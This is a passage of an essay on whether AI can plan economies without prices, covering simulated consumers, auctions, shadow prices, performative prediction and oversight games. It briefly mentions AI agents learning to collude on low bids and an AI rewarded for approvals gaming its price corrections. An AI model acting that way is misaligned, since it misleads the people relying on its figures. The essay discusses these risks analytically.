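These trends fit the model, but most of them predate the AI it describes, and mergers or cheap imports could have caused some of them. They are also poor evidence that anyone can plan without prices. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that Walmart's analysts may now know more than a local shopkeeper about a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream. But the analysts know about it because the customer keeps paying for it, so Walmart still learns what people want from their purchases, even though it has centralized the decisions.

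### Could AI spread decisions out instead?

*Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb's published comment on the paper, argues that the same technology could instead push toward decentralization. Much tacit knowledge is held at headquarters, where people understand marketing and supply chains, while local staff often follow a manual. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge transferable, the café manager may no longer need the chain. AI can also let one person do what used to take a department, and it may spread quickly. By late 2024, 40 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI. Goldfarb also has doubts about drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of firms.

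Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge can flow outward, but expect centralization to win where decisions depend heavily on one another. Neither side has decisive evidence yet. Both cite Sam Altman's forecast of a billion-dollar company with one employee, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take as a sign of concentration and Goldfarb says could equally be radical decentralization. Goldfarb's doubt about the leap from companies to whole economies still seems right to me, because a chain of cafés, unlike a planner without prices, can observe what its customers pay.

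Even a planner with perfect information could do great harm. In a column for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that the concentration of power would be a major worry even if AI could do all of the market's computing. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin had enough information, and he used it to take as much grain as possible. A planner that knew each of the five buyers' limits could use that knowledge to serve them well, or to take nearly everything they would give up, like the firm that charges every buyer a different price.

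### Satisfaction scores and votes

Surveys that ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10 avoid two faults of prices. A poor person's answer counts as much as a rich person's, and the answers can reflect things nobody trades, such as smoke and noise. But most goods matter too little to show up in the scores. People's scores typically vary by about 2 points. If a better toaster raised its owner's score by a hundredth of a point, the usual statistical rule of thumb implies that an experiment would need about 640,000 people with the toaster and as many without it to detect the effect reliably. *Large Behavior Model* (Modecrua, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) studied a retailer with 38,516 products in its catalog. Satisfaction scores are better suited to large questions, such as how much unemployment hurts people.

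Voting also puts rich and poor on equal terms, but it doesn't measure how much people care. If three residents would each gain $2 from closing a road and two would each lose $10, closure wins three to two, even though it leaves the residents $14 worse off in total. Citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations, bring out people's reasons, which prices never include. They could decide questions that no market can settle, such as which goods to distribute by need or how much extra weight to give a poor person's dollar. But an assembly would need 80 eight-hour days to spend one minute on each of the retailer's products.

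The Cosmos Institute essay describes a proposal from Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman to keep payments but tie them to results. AI intermediaries would bargain for large groups of consumers, judge how much good a supplier had done those consumers, and pay accordingly. A phone app would then earn money for improving its users' lives rather than for holding their attention. The essay objects that somebody has to define "good" for the software, and that few users would inspect the definition. That is a serious problem, though a market that pays for attention already has a bad definition of "good" built in.

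### Simulated consumers

A planner might instead give a language model a person's history and have it predict what that person would choose. Survey results make this look promising. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated consumers' answers with 9,300 human responses to 57 surveys about personal care products. The simulated answers reached 90 percent of the reliability that human answers show when a survey is repeated.

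A model that predicts how groups answer can still be poor at predicting individuals. Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) built a "digital twin" of each participant from answers to more than 500 questions, then asked the participants and their twins new questions. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people and their twins was only 0.20. On a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy, the twins scored 0.748, models given only people's demographic details scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629.

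Both of those studies compared AI answers with what people said. Several others used what people did:

- Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, used 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions and asked models for the shopper's next action.
- Modecrua and colleagues trained a model on the purchases of 1,500 retail customers, then tested it on later decisions, such as whether a customer bought a given product.
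- *Organizing LLM Inference for Aggregate Predictions from Behavioral Data* (2026) had models predict products' total purchases.
- Lee (2026), in *TwinStore*, sent simulated shoppers through a virtual store and compared their receipts with those of real households.

| What the AI predicted | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A shopper's next action (Lu and colleagues) | 17.3% correct after training on shopping records | 11.9% for the best model without that training |
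| Whether a session ended in a purchase (Lu and colleagues) | F1 score of 33.9% after the same training | 20.0% for the best model without it |
| Four kinds of shopping decision (Modecrua and colleagues) | 88.7% for the model trained on purchases | 80.1% for GPT-5.5 |
| Which of two shopping trips was real (Modecrua and colleagues) | 68.9% for the model trained on purchases | 81.2% for GPT-5.5, 50% for guessing |
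| Products' total purchases, in two datasets (*Organizing LLM Inference for Aggregate Predictions from Behavioral Data*) | Rank correlation 85% and 89% as high as the comparison | Best conventional model trained on the data |
| Mix of product categories on receipts (Lee) | Differed from real receipts by 0.017 to 0.018 | Real households' own mix drifted by 0.012 |

The F1 score combines missed purchases and false alarms into one figure, with 100 percent as the best. Predicting the exact next click is a harsh test, and the models that Lu and colleagues used are now old. The good results for the retail model and the virtual store come from tests by their own developers, so they call for some caution.

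Language models' best results are for totals, which are all a planner needs to decide how much bread to bake, but conventional statistical models still did better on totals. *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026) likewise found that off-the-shelf language models did worse than conventional ones at predicting which products customers would buy again, on all three of its retail datasets. Deciding who should get a scarce good also requires knowing about individuals, and language models' results for individuals vary a great deal with the task.

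Much of the accuracy also comes from data that the market produces. In a harder set of tests by Modecrua and colleagues, their model did little better than chance when its instructions contained no evidence about the customer's behavior. Its accuracy reached about 60 percent when the instructions listed the names of similar items, and 95.9 percent when one clear line summarized the similarity. If a planner closed the shops, it would get no new purchase records, and its old ones would soon be out of date.

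Simulated customers are also too willing to buy. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examined 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which led to a payment. At several points in a conversation, a model wrote the customer's next message, which Chen compared with the real one. The model imitated eventual buyers well. Among people who never paid, however, 25.1 percent of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 percent of the simulated ones. Telling the model that it could lose interest mostly shifted the error to the simulated buyers, who became too reluctant. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in travel choices, where models' decisions generally implied a higher willingness to pay than human benchmarks. A planner that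 trusted simulated customers would produce too much of whatever it asked them about.

Better models may fix these errors, but even a perfect simulation of shoppers would reproduce the ways that purchases misrepresent what people want. The twin of a patient who can't afford an operation would turn it down too, and the twin of someone trying to give up chips would still buy them. The planner would get the evidence that prices already give faster, but it would still have to work out what that evidence showed about people's preferences.

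### Why a bid is more than an answer

People have a reason to exaggerate when they know that a planner will act on what they tell it. Suppose one unit of a good is available, and three people value it at $10, $8 and $6. The planner asks each of them how much they value it and promises to give it free to whoever names the highest figure. The person who values it at $6 loses nothing by saying $1,000, and neither do the others, so the planner can't tell from their answers who values it most. Surveys about goods that nobody sells have a milder form of this problem, and so would a digital twin that learned from its owner's statements, since the owner could train it to exaggerate.

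A price discourages people from exaggerating how much they want something, because anyone who claims to want it more has to give up more to get it. But an ordinary sale doesn't show the most a buyer would pay, and in an auction where winners pay their own bids, people bid less than the good is worth to them. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analyzed a rule that avoids both problems. Everyone submits a sealed bid, the highest bidder wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid.

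If all three people bid honestly, the first wins with $10, pays $8 and gains $2. Bidding $9 instead would change nothing, since the price would still be $8. Bidding $7 would lose the auction and the $2. Now take the person who values the unit at $8, and suppose the highest rival bid is either $7 or $10:

| Bid by the person who values the unit at $8 | Gain if the highest rival bid is $7 | Gain if the highest rival bid is $10 |
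|---|---|---|
| $6 | $0 (loses the auction) | $0 (loses the auction) |
| $8 | $1 | $0 (loses the auction) |
| $11 | $1 | −$2 |

The honest bid does at least as well as the others in both columns, and it would do so no matter what the rivals bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether they win, but the price they pay depends only on the rivals' bids. An honest bid wins whenever that price is below the bidder's value and loses whenever it is above. This is the result the bidder wants, and they can get it without guessing what anyone else will do.

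The rule extends to the five-buyer market. If each person wants one unit and the three winners all pay the highest losing bid, each buyer again does best by bidding honestly. The buyers with limits of $10, $8 and $6 win and pay $4 each, which is what a unit is worth to the highest losing bidder. A planner who uses this rule to get honest answers has therefore reintroduced a price, and it is at the bottom of the range in which the market price would settle.

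People could bid with tokens from equal budgets instead of dollars. They would still have to give up a claim on one good to bid for another, without letting the rich outbid the poor. But honest bids don't correct bidders' mistakes about what a good will do for them.

People also lose their reason to bid honestly if their bids can affect them after the auction. A planner that remembers a $10 bid could set a minimum price of $9.99 the next time, and people who expected this would hide how much they wanted things. To keep bids honest, the planner would have to convince people that it would not use their bids to charge them more later, which is harder when it is the only seller. Rival bidders could also agree to bid low, and some AI agents have learned to do this without an agreement.

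## How should an AI system use prices it only partly trusts?

An AI system that allocates resources would lose its best evidence of what people will give up to get something if it ignored prices. Governments have long faced a milder version of the problem of unreliable prices when deciding whether to build roads and factories in economies where tariffs, subsidies and monopolies distort prices. Economists have usually advised governments to adjust prices for these distortions and keep using them.

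### Shadow prices in practice

In *Policy Reform, Shadow Prices, and Market Prices*, Drèze and Stern (1990) define a good's shadow price as the gain in social welfare from having one more unit of it. A small project that makes a profit at shadow prices therefore raises social welfare. A large project can change the prices, so its planners also have to estimate those changes.

Ian Little and James Mirrlees turned the idea into a practical method for developing countries and reviewed it in *Project Appraisal and Planning Twenty Years On* (Little and Mirrlees, 1990). The analyst uses world prices for goods that the country trades. For most minor inputs, the analyst multiplies the market price by a conversion factor estimated once for a whole category of goods, and does the same for wages with a separate factor.

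Suppose a government is considering a car factory behind a tariff that keeps cheaper foreign cars out:

| Per car | Market price | Correction | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished car | $15,000 | Use the price of an imported car | $10,000 |
| Imported parts | $8,000 | None | $8,000 |
| Labor | $3,000 | Multiply by 0.6, since some workers would otherwise be idle | $1,800 |
| Local services | $1,000 | Multiply by 0.8 | $800 |
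| Profit | $3,000 | | −$600 |

The factory makes money only because of the tariff, and the country would do better to import the cars. A critic who thinks the labor factor should be 0.3 can change one line of the table and find that the factory now makes $300. An AI system that corrects prices should keep the same kind of record, with the evidence for each correction and the date someone last checked it. Otherwise it may subtract the same harm twice, or keep correcting for a tariff the government has abolished.

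The right correction to a price also depends on what happens after the decision. If a project needs more steel, the steel might come from abroad at $500 a ton or from a subsidized local mill that uses $800 of resources per ton. Little and Mirrlees say that the analyst has to guess which source the government will allow, and that the best advice may be to go ahead only if the inputs are imported. Drèze and Stern say more generally that shadow prices depend on what the planner controls. A city housing office and a finance ministry could therefore have good reason to use different shadow prices for the same apartment, because only the ministry can change taxes.

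The World Bank adopted much of this method in the 1970s, and its staff and consultants estimated conversion factors for nearly twenty countries. By 1990, according to Little and Mirrlees, the Bank rarely used more than one standard factor. The method was laborious, and the Bank's incentives also discouraged its use. Its president, Robert McNamara, was greatly expanding lending, and analysts who reported honestly that several projects were bad would not have been promoted. Estimated returns grew more and more optimistic without justification.

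An AI system rewarded for approving projects would have the same incentive to adjust its corrections until projects passed. Comparing forecasts with results is a slow remedy, since a dam's results take decades to arrive. Little and Mirrlees suggest that independent inspectors redo a random sample of appraisals soon after the originals. They also estimate that careful appraisal is worth at least 2 percent of the average project's net value, which would pay for a lot of work on a dam but very little on a small purchase such as a toaster.

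### Combining a price with other evidence

Even a corrected price is only an estimate, so a system should combine it with other evidence. Suppose a city's AI system is deciding how many air purifiers to buy for residents. Purifiers sell for $130, but experiments show that sponsored recommendations have pushed up the price by $30. The system subtracts $30 and gets $100, with a typical error of $20, including uncertainty about the correction. A survey suggests that one more purifier is worth $60, with a typical error of $40.

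If the two errors are independent and average zero, the best way to combine the figures is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its error. The price has a precision of 1/400 and the survey 1/1,600, so the price gets four times the weight:

(4 × 100 + 1 × 60) / 5 = 92.

The combined estimate has a typical error of about $18, a little better than the price alone.

Now suppose AI agents do much of the buying, and their shared mistakes add an error of $40 that could go in either direction. The squares of the errors add, so the price's squared error rises from 400 to 2,000 (400 + 1,600), and the price becomes less precise than the survey. The estimate drops to about $78. Recording more sales wouldn't help, because shared mistakes don't cancel out.

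This method handles noise but not bias, meaning an error whose direction the system already knows. If the system had left the $30 of sponsorship in the price, it would have combined $130 with $60 and got $116. Treating the $30 as extra noise would give about $99, well above the corrected estimate of $92. More data would make the mistake worse. If enough sales cut the price's random error to $5, the uncorrected estimate would be about $129, and the system would be very confident in it.

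The method also fails when two pieces of evidence share a source. Suppose the system asks simulated consumers about purifiers, and their answers also suggest $100 with an error of $20. Counting these answers as independent evidence would raise the estimate from $92 to about $96. But if the simulation was trained on the same purchases that set the price, its answers add no new evidence.

### When acting on a price changes it

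A large enough AI system will move prices by acting on them. In a market with three units of a good and five buyers who would pay up to $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2 for one, the price is about $5. Suppose the system takes that price as a sign of need and buys one unit for a public program. This leaves two units for the other buyers, and the price rises to between $6 and $8. If the system reads the rise as growing need and buys another unit, the price climbs to between $8 and $10, though nobody wants the good any more than before. The system can avoid this mistake by accounting for the effect of its own purchases on the price.

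Other people's reactions are harder to account for. If the city sends extra supplies wherever prices are high, two dealers can sell the same purifiers back and forth at $200 to attract those supplies. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The economist Robert Lucas similarly argued in the 1970s that past data show how people behaved under old policies, and that they may behave differently once the policies change.

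Publishing a prediction can be enough to change what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on such predictions, gives the example of a traffic service that reports a clear road, which then fills up as drivers switch to it. Other predictions can help make themselves true. Recommending a video makes people more likely to watch it because it is displayed prominently, and *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) notes that estimates from the property site Zillow directly affect house sale prices.

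Suppose a house would sell for $300,000 if nobody published an estimate, and the sale price moves a fraction *k* of the way from there toward any published estimate *E*:

sale price = 300,000 + *k*(*E* − 300,000).

If *k* is 0.9 and the site publishes an estimate of $400,000, the house sells for $390,000. The estimate is only $10,000 above the sale price, but it is $100,000 above what buyers would have paid without it.

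If the site then retrains on sale prices, its next estimate for a similar house will be $390,000, and the error shrinks by a tenth each round. After ten rounds, the estimate is still about $35,000 too high. If *k* is 1, every house sells at its estimate, so the error never shows up in the sales. If *k* is more than 1, the error grows. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a general theorem that repeated retraining settles down if the data don't respond too strongly to the model and the error measure is well behaved. They compare the points where retraining settles to echo chambers, because the data at such a point give no reason to change the model even if a much better one exists.

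A system can predict people's behavior well by learning what they will do or by steering them toward behavior that is easier to predict. For example, a shopping platform that put the same kettle at the top of every page could easily forecast demand for kettles. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions are always possible, regardless of how they influence the outcome, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. A system's forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that it understands what people want.

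One remedy is to vary some prices at random. Suppose umbrella sellers charge $8 on wet days and sell 100, and charge $5 on dry days and sell 40. A system that learned only from those records might conclude that raising the price sells more umbrellas. If it randomly chose half the shops to charge $7 on wet days, and they sold 120 while the shops still charging $8 sold 100, it would learn that the extra dollar loses 20 sales. The price differences should be small, because chance decides who pays more. Buyers who notice the experiment may also wait for a cheap day, which would make them look more sensitive to price than they are.

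A second remedy is to keep some purchases free of the system's influence. An assistant could show a random group of shoppers unranked lists and learn mainly from what they choose. If the group were scattered across a city, though, its members would still see best-seller lists and prices that the assistant's other users had shaped. Leaving whole towns without recommendations would give cleaner evidence but would cost more. Even then, purchases would reflect people's habits and incomes, so the earlier corrections would still be necessary.

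The system can also expect its evidence to go out of date and collect more after each change. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of AI methods for designing economic rules, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) describe a paradox in which designers need a good model of people to find a good rule, but can observe how people behave under the rule only after introducing it. To deal with this, researchers in one project they review repeatedly collected people's votes on a rule, trained a better rule on models of those voters, and tried it on new people. After about seven cycles, the rule was more popular than strong alternatives that people had designed.

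### Asking before acting

Better measurement doesn't help if the system has the wrong goal. Its designers may tell it to maximize the total amount people bid because that worked in the markets where they tested it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a system should treat such an instruction as evidence of what its designers want. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach its target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it where there are only lawns and dirt paths, so her instructions don't mention lava, and a robot that followed them literally might drive into it.

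The method considers many goals the designer might have had in mind. It gives more weight to a goal if following the stated instruction in the test setting would have served that goal well. Goals that lead to the same behavior in testing remain about equally likely, and the robot becomes cautious wherever those goals call for different actions.

Suppose designers test an allocating system on olives and umbrellas, among people with similar incomes. Maximizing dollars and maximizing benefit lead to the same choices there, so the tests can't show which one the designers meant. A shortage of medicine then hits a city with rich and poor residents:

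| | Score if the designers meant dollars | Score if they meant benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Sell to the highest bidders | 100 | 20 |
| Give everyone an equal ration | 70 | 60 |

A literal system sells, but one that considers the two goals equally likely expects a score of 60 from selling and 65 from rationing, so it rations. It would do better to ask the designers which goal they meant. Depending on their answer, it would then score either 100 or 60, for an average of 80, which is 15 points more than it expects from rationing without asking.

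*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a system should let a person stop it. The system can act at once, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. Suppose high prices suggest moving 1,000 purifiers to another district, and the system assigns a 60 percent chance to the move doing 10 units of good and a 40 percent chance to it doing 10 units of harm. Acting at once is worth 2 units on average. Proposing the move to a person who always judges correctly is worth 6, because that person would block it if it were harmful.

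People also make mistakes. If the person blocks good moves and approves bad ones at the same rate, proposing is better in this example as long as that rate is below 40 percent. If the system were 95 percent sure of the move, the rate would have to be below 5 percent. With equal stakes like these, the system should wait whenever the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A system that is overconfident in its prices, or in its corrections to them, will therefore stop asking too soon. The calculation also assumes that the person knows something the system doesn't, which may not be true if both look at the same price charts.

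When the system can't wait for approval, it can often make its decisions easier to undo. Suppose a permanent clinic in a district with high prices for medical care would do 10 units of good if the demand is real and 6 units of harm if it isn't, and both are equally likely. Building it immediately would do 2 units of good on average. Renting a temporary building first would reduce the benefit by 1 unit but show whether the demand is real. The system could then build the permanent clinic for a net gain of 9 or close the temporary one for a loss of 1, which averages to a gain of 4. Little and Mirrlees conceded that their original method had probably understated the value of such flexibility.

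A person who knows that a system is learning can also teach it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot share the same goal, to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. In one example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would conclude that the person strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, for a total value of 46.9. Making one of each is worth slightly less at first, but it leads the robot to make 50 of each, which raises the total to 51.

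People make most purchases to get the product, not to tell an AI system what they prefer. A shopping assistant could therefore learn more by asking its user why they bought the cheaper kettle than by observing several more kettle sales.

Researchers are still working out how to use these ideas at scale. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, note that finding the best strategies is generally impractical, but identify a class of cases where one exchange is enough to determine what the person wants. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant to help people build things in the video game Minecraft without being told the goal, though its method needs a model of how people respond. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient learning methods for assistance games in which the person and the assistant interact repeatedly.

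*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the more basic objection that these systems are uncertain about which utility function a person has, but not about whether a utility function is the right way to describe what the person cares about. If someone has no exchange rate between salary and living near a parent, the system would still assign them one. That is a reason to let people reject the system's questions as well as answer them.

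### "The AI Economist"

In the games above, the machine tries to learn one person's goal. A system that serves a whole society needs a rule for combining many people's interests, and so far designers have usually chosen that rule themselves. A prominent example is *The AI Economist*, a tax-setting system that Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) published in *Science Advances*.

An earlier and longer version by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) describes the setup. Four or ten simulated workers move around a small world, gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for income. A simulated planner sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years and shares the revenue equally. The workers learn to maximize the benefit they get from after-tax income, minus the burden of work. The planner learns to maximize one of two measures of social welfare: an average of the workers' well-being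 that gives more weight to those who earn less, or equality multiplied by total production.

With four workers, the planner beat a standard formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez by more than 8 percent on the first measure and 12 percent on the second. With ten workers the gains were 2 and 8.6 percent. The planner did this even though high earners learned to shift income between years to reduce their taxes.

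The simulation also illustrates Lucas's warning. Saez's formula requires an estimate of how strongly people's incomes respond to taxes. The usual method of estimating this from the simulated workers' records gave 0.87, but the formula produced the best results when Zheng and colleagues used about 3. Much of the difference arose because workers affected one another. When the planner raised taxes on the best builder, the builder bought less wood and stone, and the poorer workers who gathered them earned less.

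The ranking of the tax systems depended on the measure. Saez's formula always scored higher than a version of the American tax system on weighted well-being, but often scored lower on the product of equality and production. The planner could optimize either measure, but it could not determine which one the workers would have chosen.

The results are far from a usable tax policy. Zheng and colleagues say they can't give an intuitive explanation of the planner's tax rates, and warn that someone could use a future version to increase inequality and use the AI system to avoid responsibility. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that the original planner set marginal tax rates above 50 percent at every income level, and up to 80 percent on lower incomes, which voters would be unlikely to accept. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021),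 calls itself a proof of concept and doesn't endorse using its policies.

Some evidence suggests that the approach can work with people. In the first version, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) hired online workers to play the game for money. The AI system's taxes balanced equality and production about as well as Saez's formula and did better on weighted well-being. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model set taxes in a different simulation and also beat Saez's formula.

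Tacchetti and colleagues contrast this with a system that learned its goal from votes. Four players received different numbers of coins and decided how many to put into a shared fund, which grew before the system divided it among them. The system learned to reward players according to the share of their coins they gave, so it treated someone who gave 1 coin out of 2 much like someone who gave 5 out of 10. It returned little to players who gave less than about half of their coins. This rule won more votes than the alternatives the researchers had devised. But the researchers themselves had chosen to decide by simple majority, which favored the three poorer players over the richer one.

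### Who should be allowed to correct a price?

A price of $130 for an air purifier reflects the decisions of thousands of buyers, while a $30 correction to that price may reflect one analyst's opinion. Whoever sets the correction helps decide who gets purifiers. A company that sold purifiers and ran the city's system for allocating them could find biases only in its rivals' prices. Even an honest designer may mistake their own tastes for everyone's real interests and dismiss purchases they dislike as manipulated. A system that distrusts prices may then impose its maker's views through corrections too numerous for anyone to check.

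Those who favor corrections reply that using raw prices also imposes a view. Drèze and Stern say that the slogan "a dollar is a dollar is a dollar" is itself a value judgment, because it gives everyone's money the same weight. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, extend the point to AI systems that decide who gets loans, jobs or school places. Even training such a system to be right as often as possible gives a correct prediction about each person the same weight, even if it matters more to some people than to others.

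A system can't avoid choosing weights, but that doesn't mean its maker should choose them. Equal weights also have the practical advantage that anyone can check them and nobody can quietly adjust them to help a friend. A correction should therefore improve on the raw price by enough to justify the opportunity for abuse it creates. Who can best authorize a correction depends on what it corrects.

Users can authorize corrections for their own mistakes. Someone trying to give up chips can tell a shopping assistant to ignore their late-night orders, and can change their mind later. But users can't set the correction for harm to others, because a buyer would want no correction and a neighbor would want a very large one. A public regulator is better placed to set it, since it can publish its evidence and be challenged in court. Elections can still change the figure abruptly, as they did with the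 US social cost of carbon.

Welfare weights are harder to justify by evidence alone, because they also express a view about fairness. An elected government has a better claim to set them than a software company, especially if the government also shows the unweighted results, as the Green Book requires. Tacchetti and colleagues also discuss choosing representatives by lot, and argue that voting without deliberation and institutions is only a limited form of democracy.

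*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine the preferences of everyone an AI system affects, even when people might misstate them to get their way. Two of the methods it analyzes give nobody a reason to lie. One holds a separate yes-or-no vote on each question, and the other picks a person at random and follows their wishes.

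Both methods ignore how much people care, as did the vote that closed a road and left five residents $14 worse off in total. Letting one of those residents, chosen at random, decide would close the road 60 percent of the time, for an average total loss of $8.40. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to limit the harm to any person or group. A limit of $5 per resident would keep the road open, because two residents would each lose $10 if it closed. But the system would have to know what each resident stood to lose, and residents who wanted the road open would have a reason to exaggerate their losses.

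Somebody without a stake in a correction should be able to check it, whoever authorized it. Little and Mirrlees's proposal for the World Bank would work here too, with outside inspectors re-estimating a random sample of an AI system's corrections. If they found that sponsorship had raised the price of purifiers by $5, not $30, the city could use the system's records to find and reconsider the decisions that had relied on the wrong figure.
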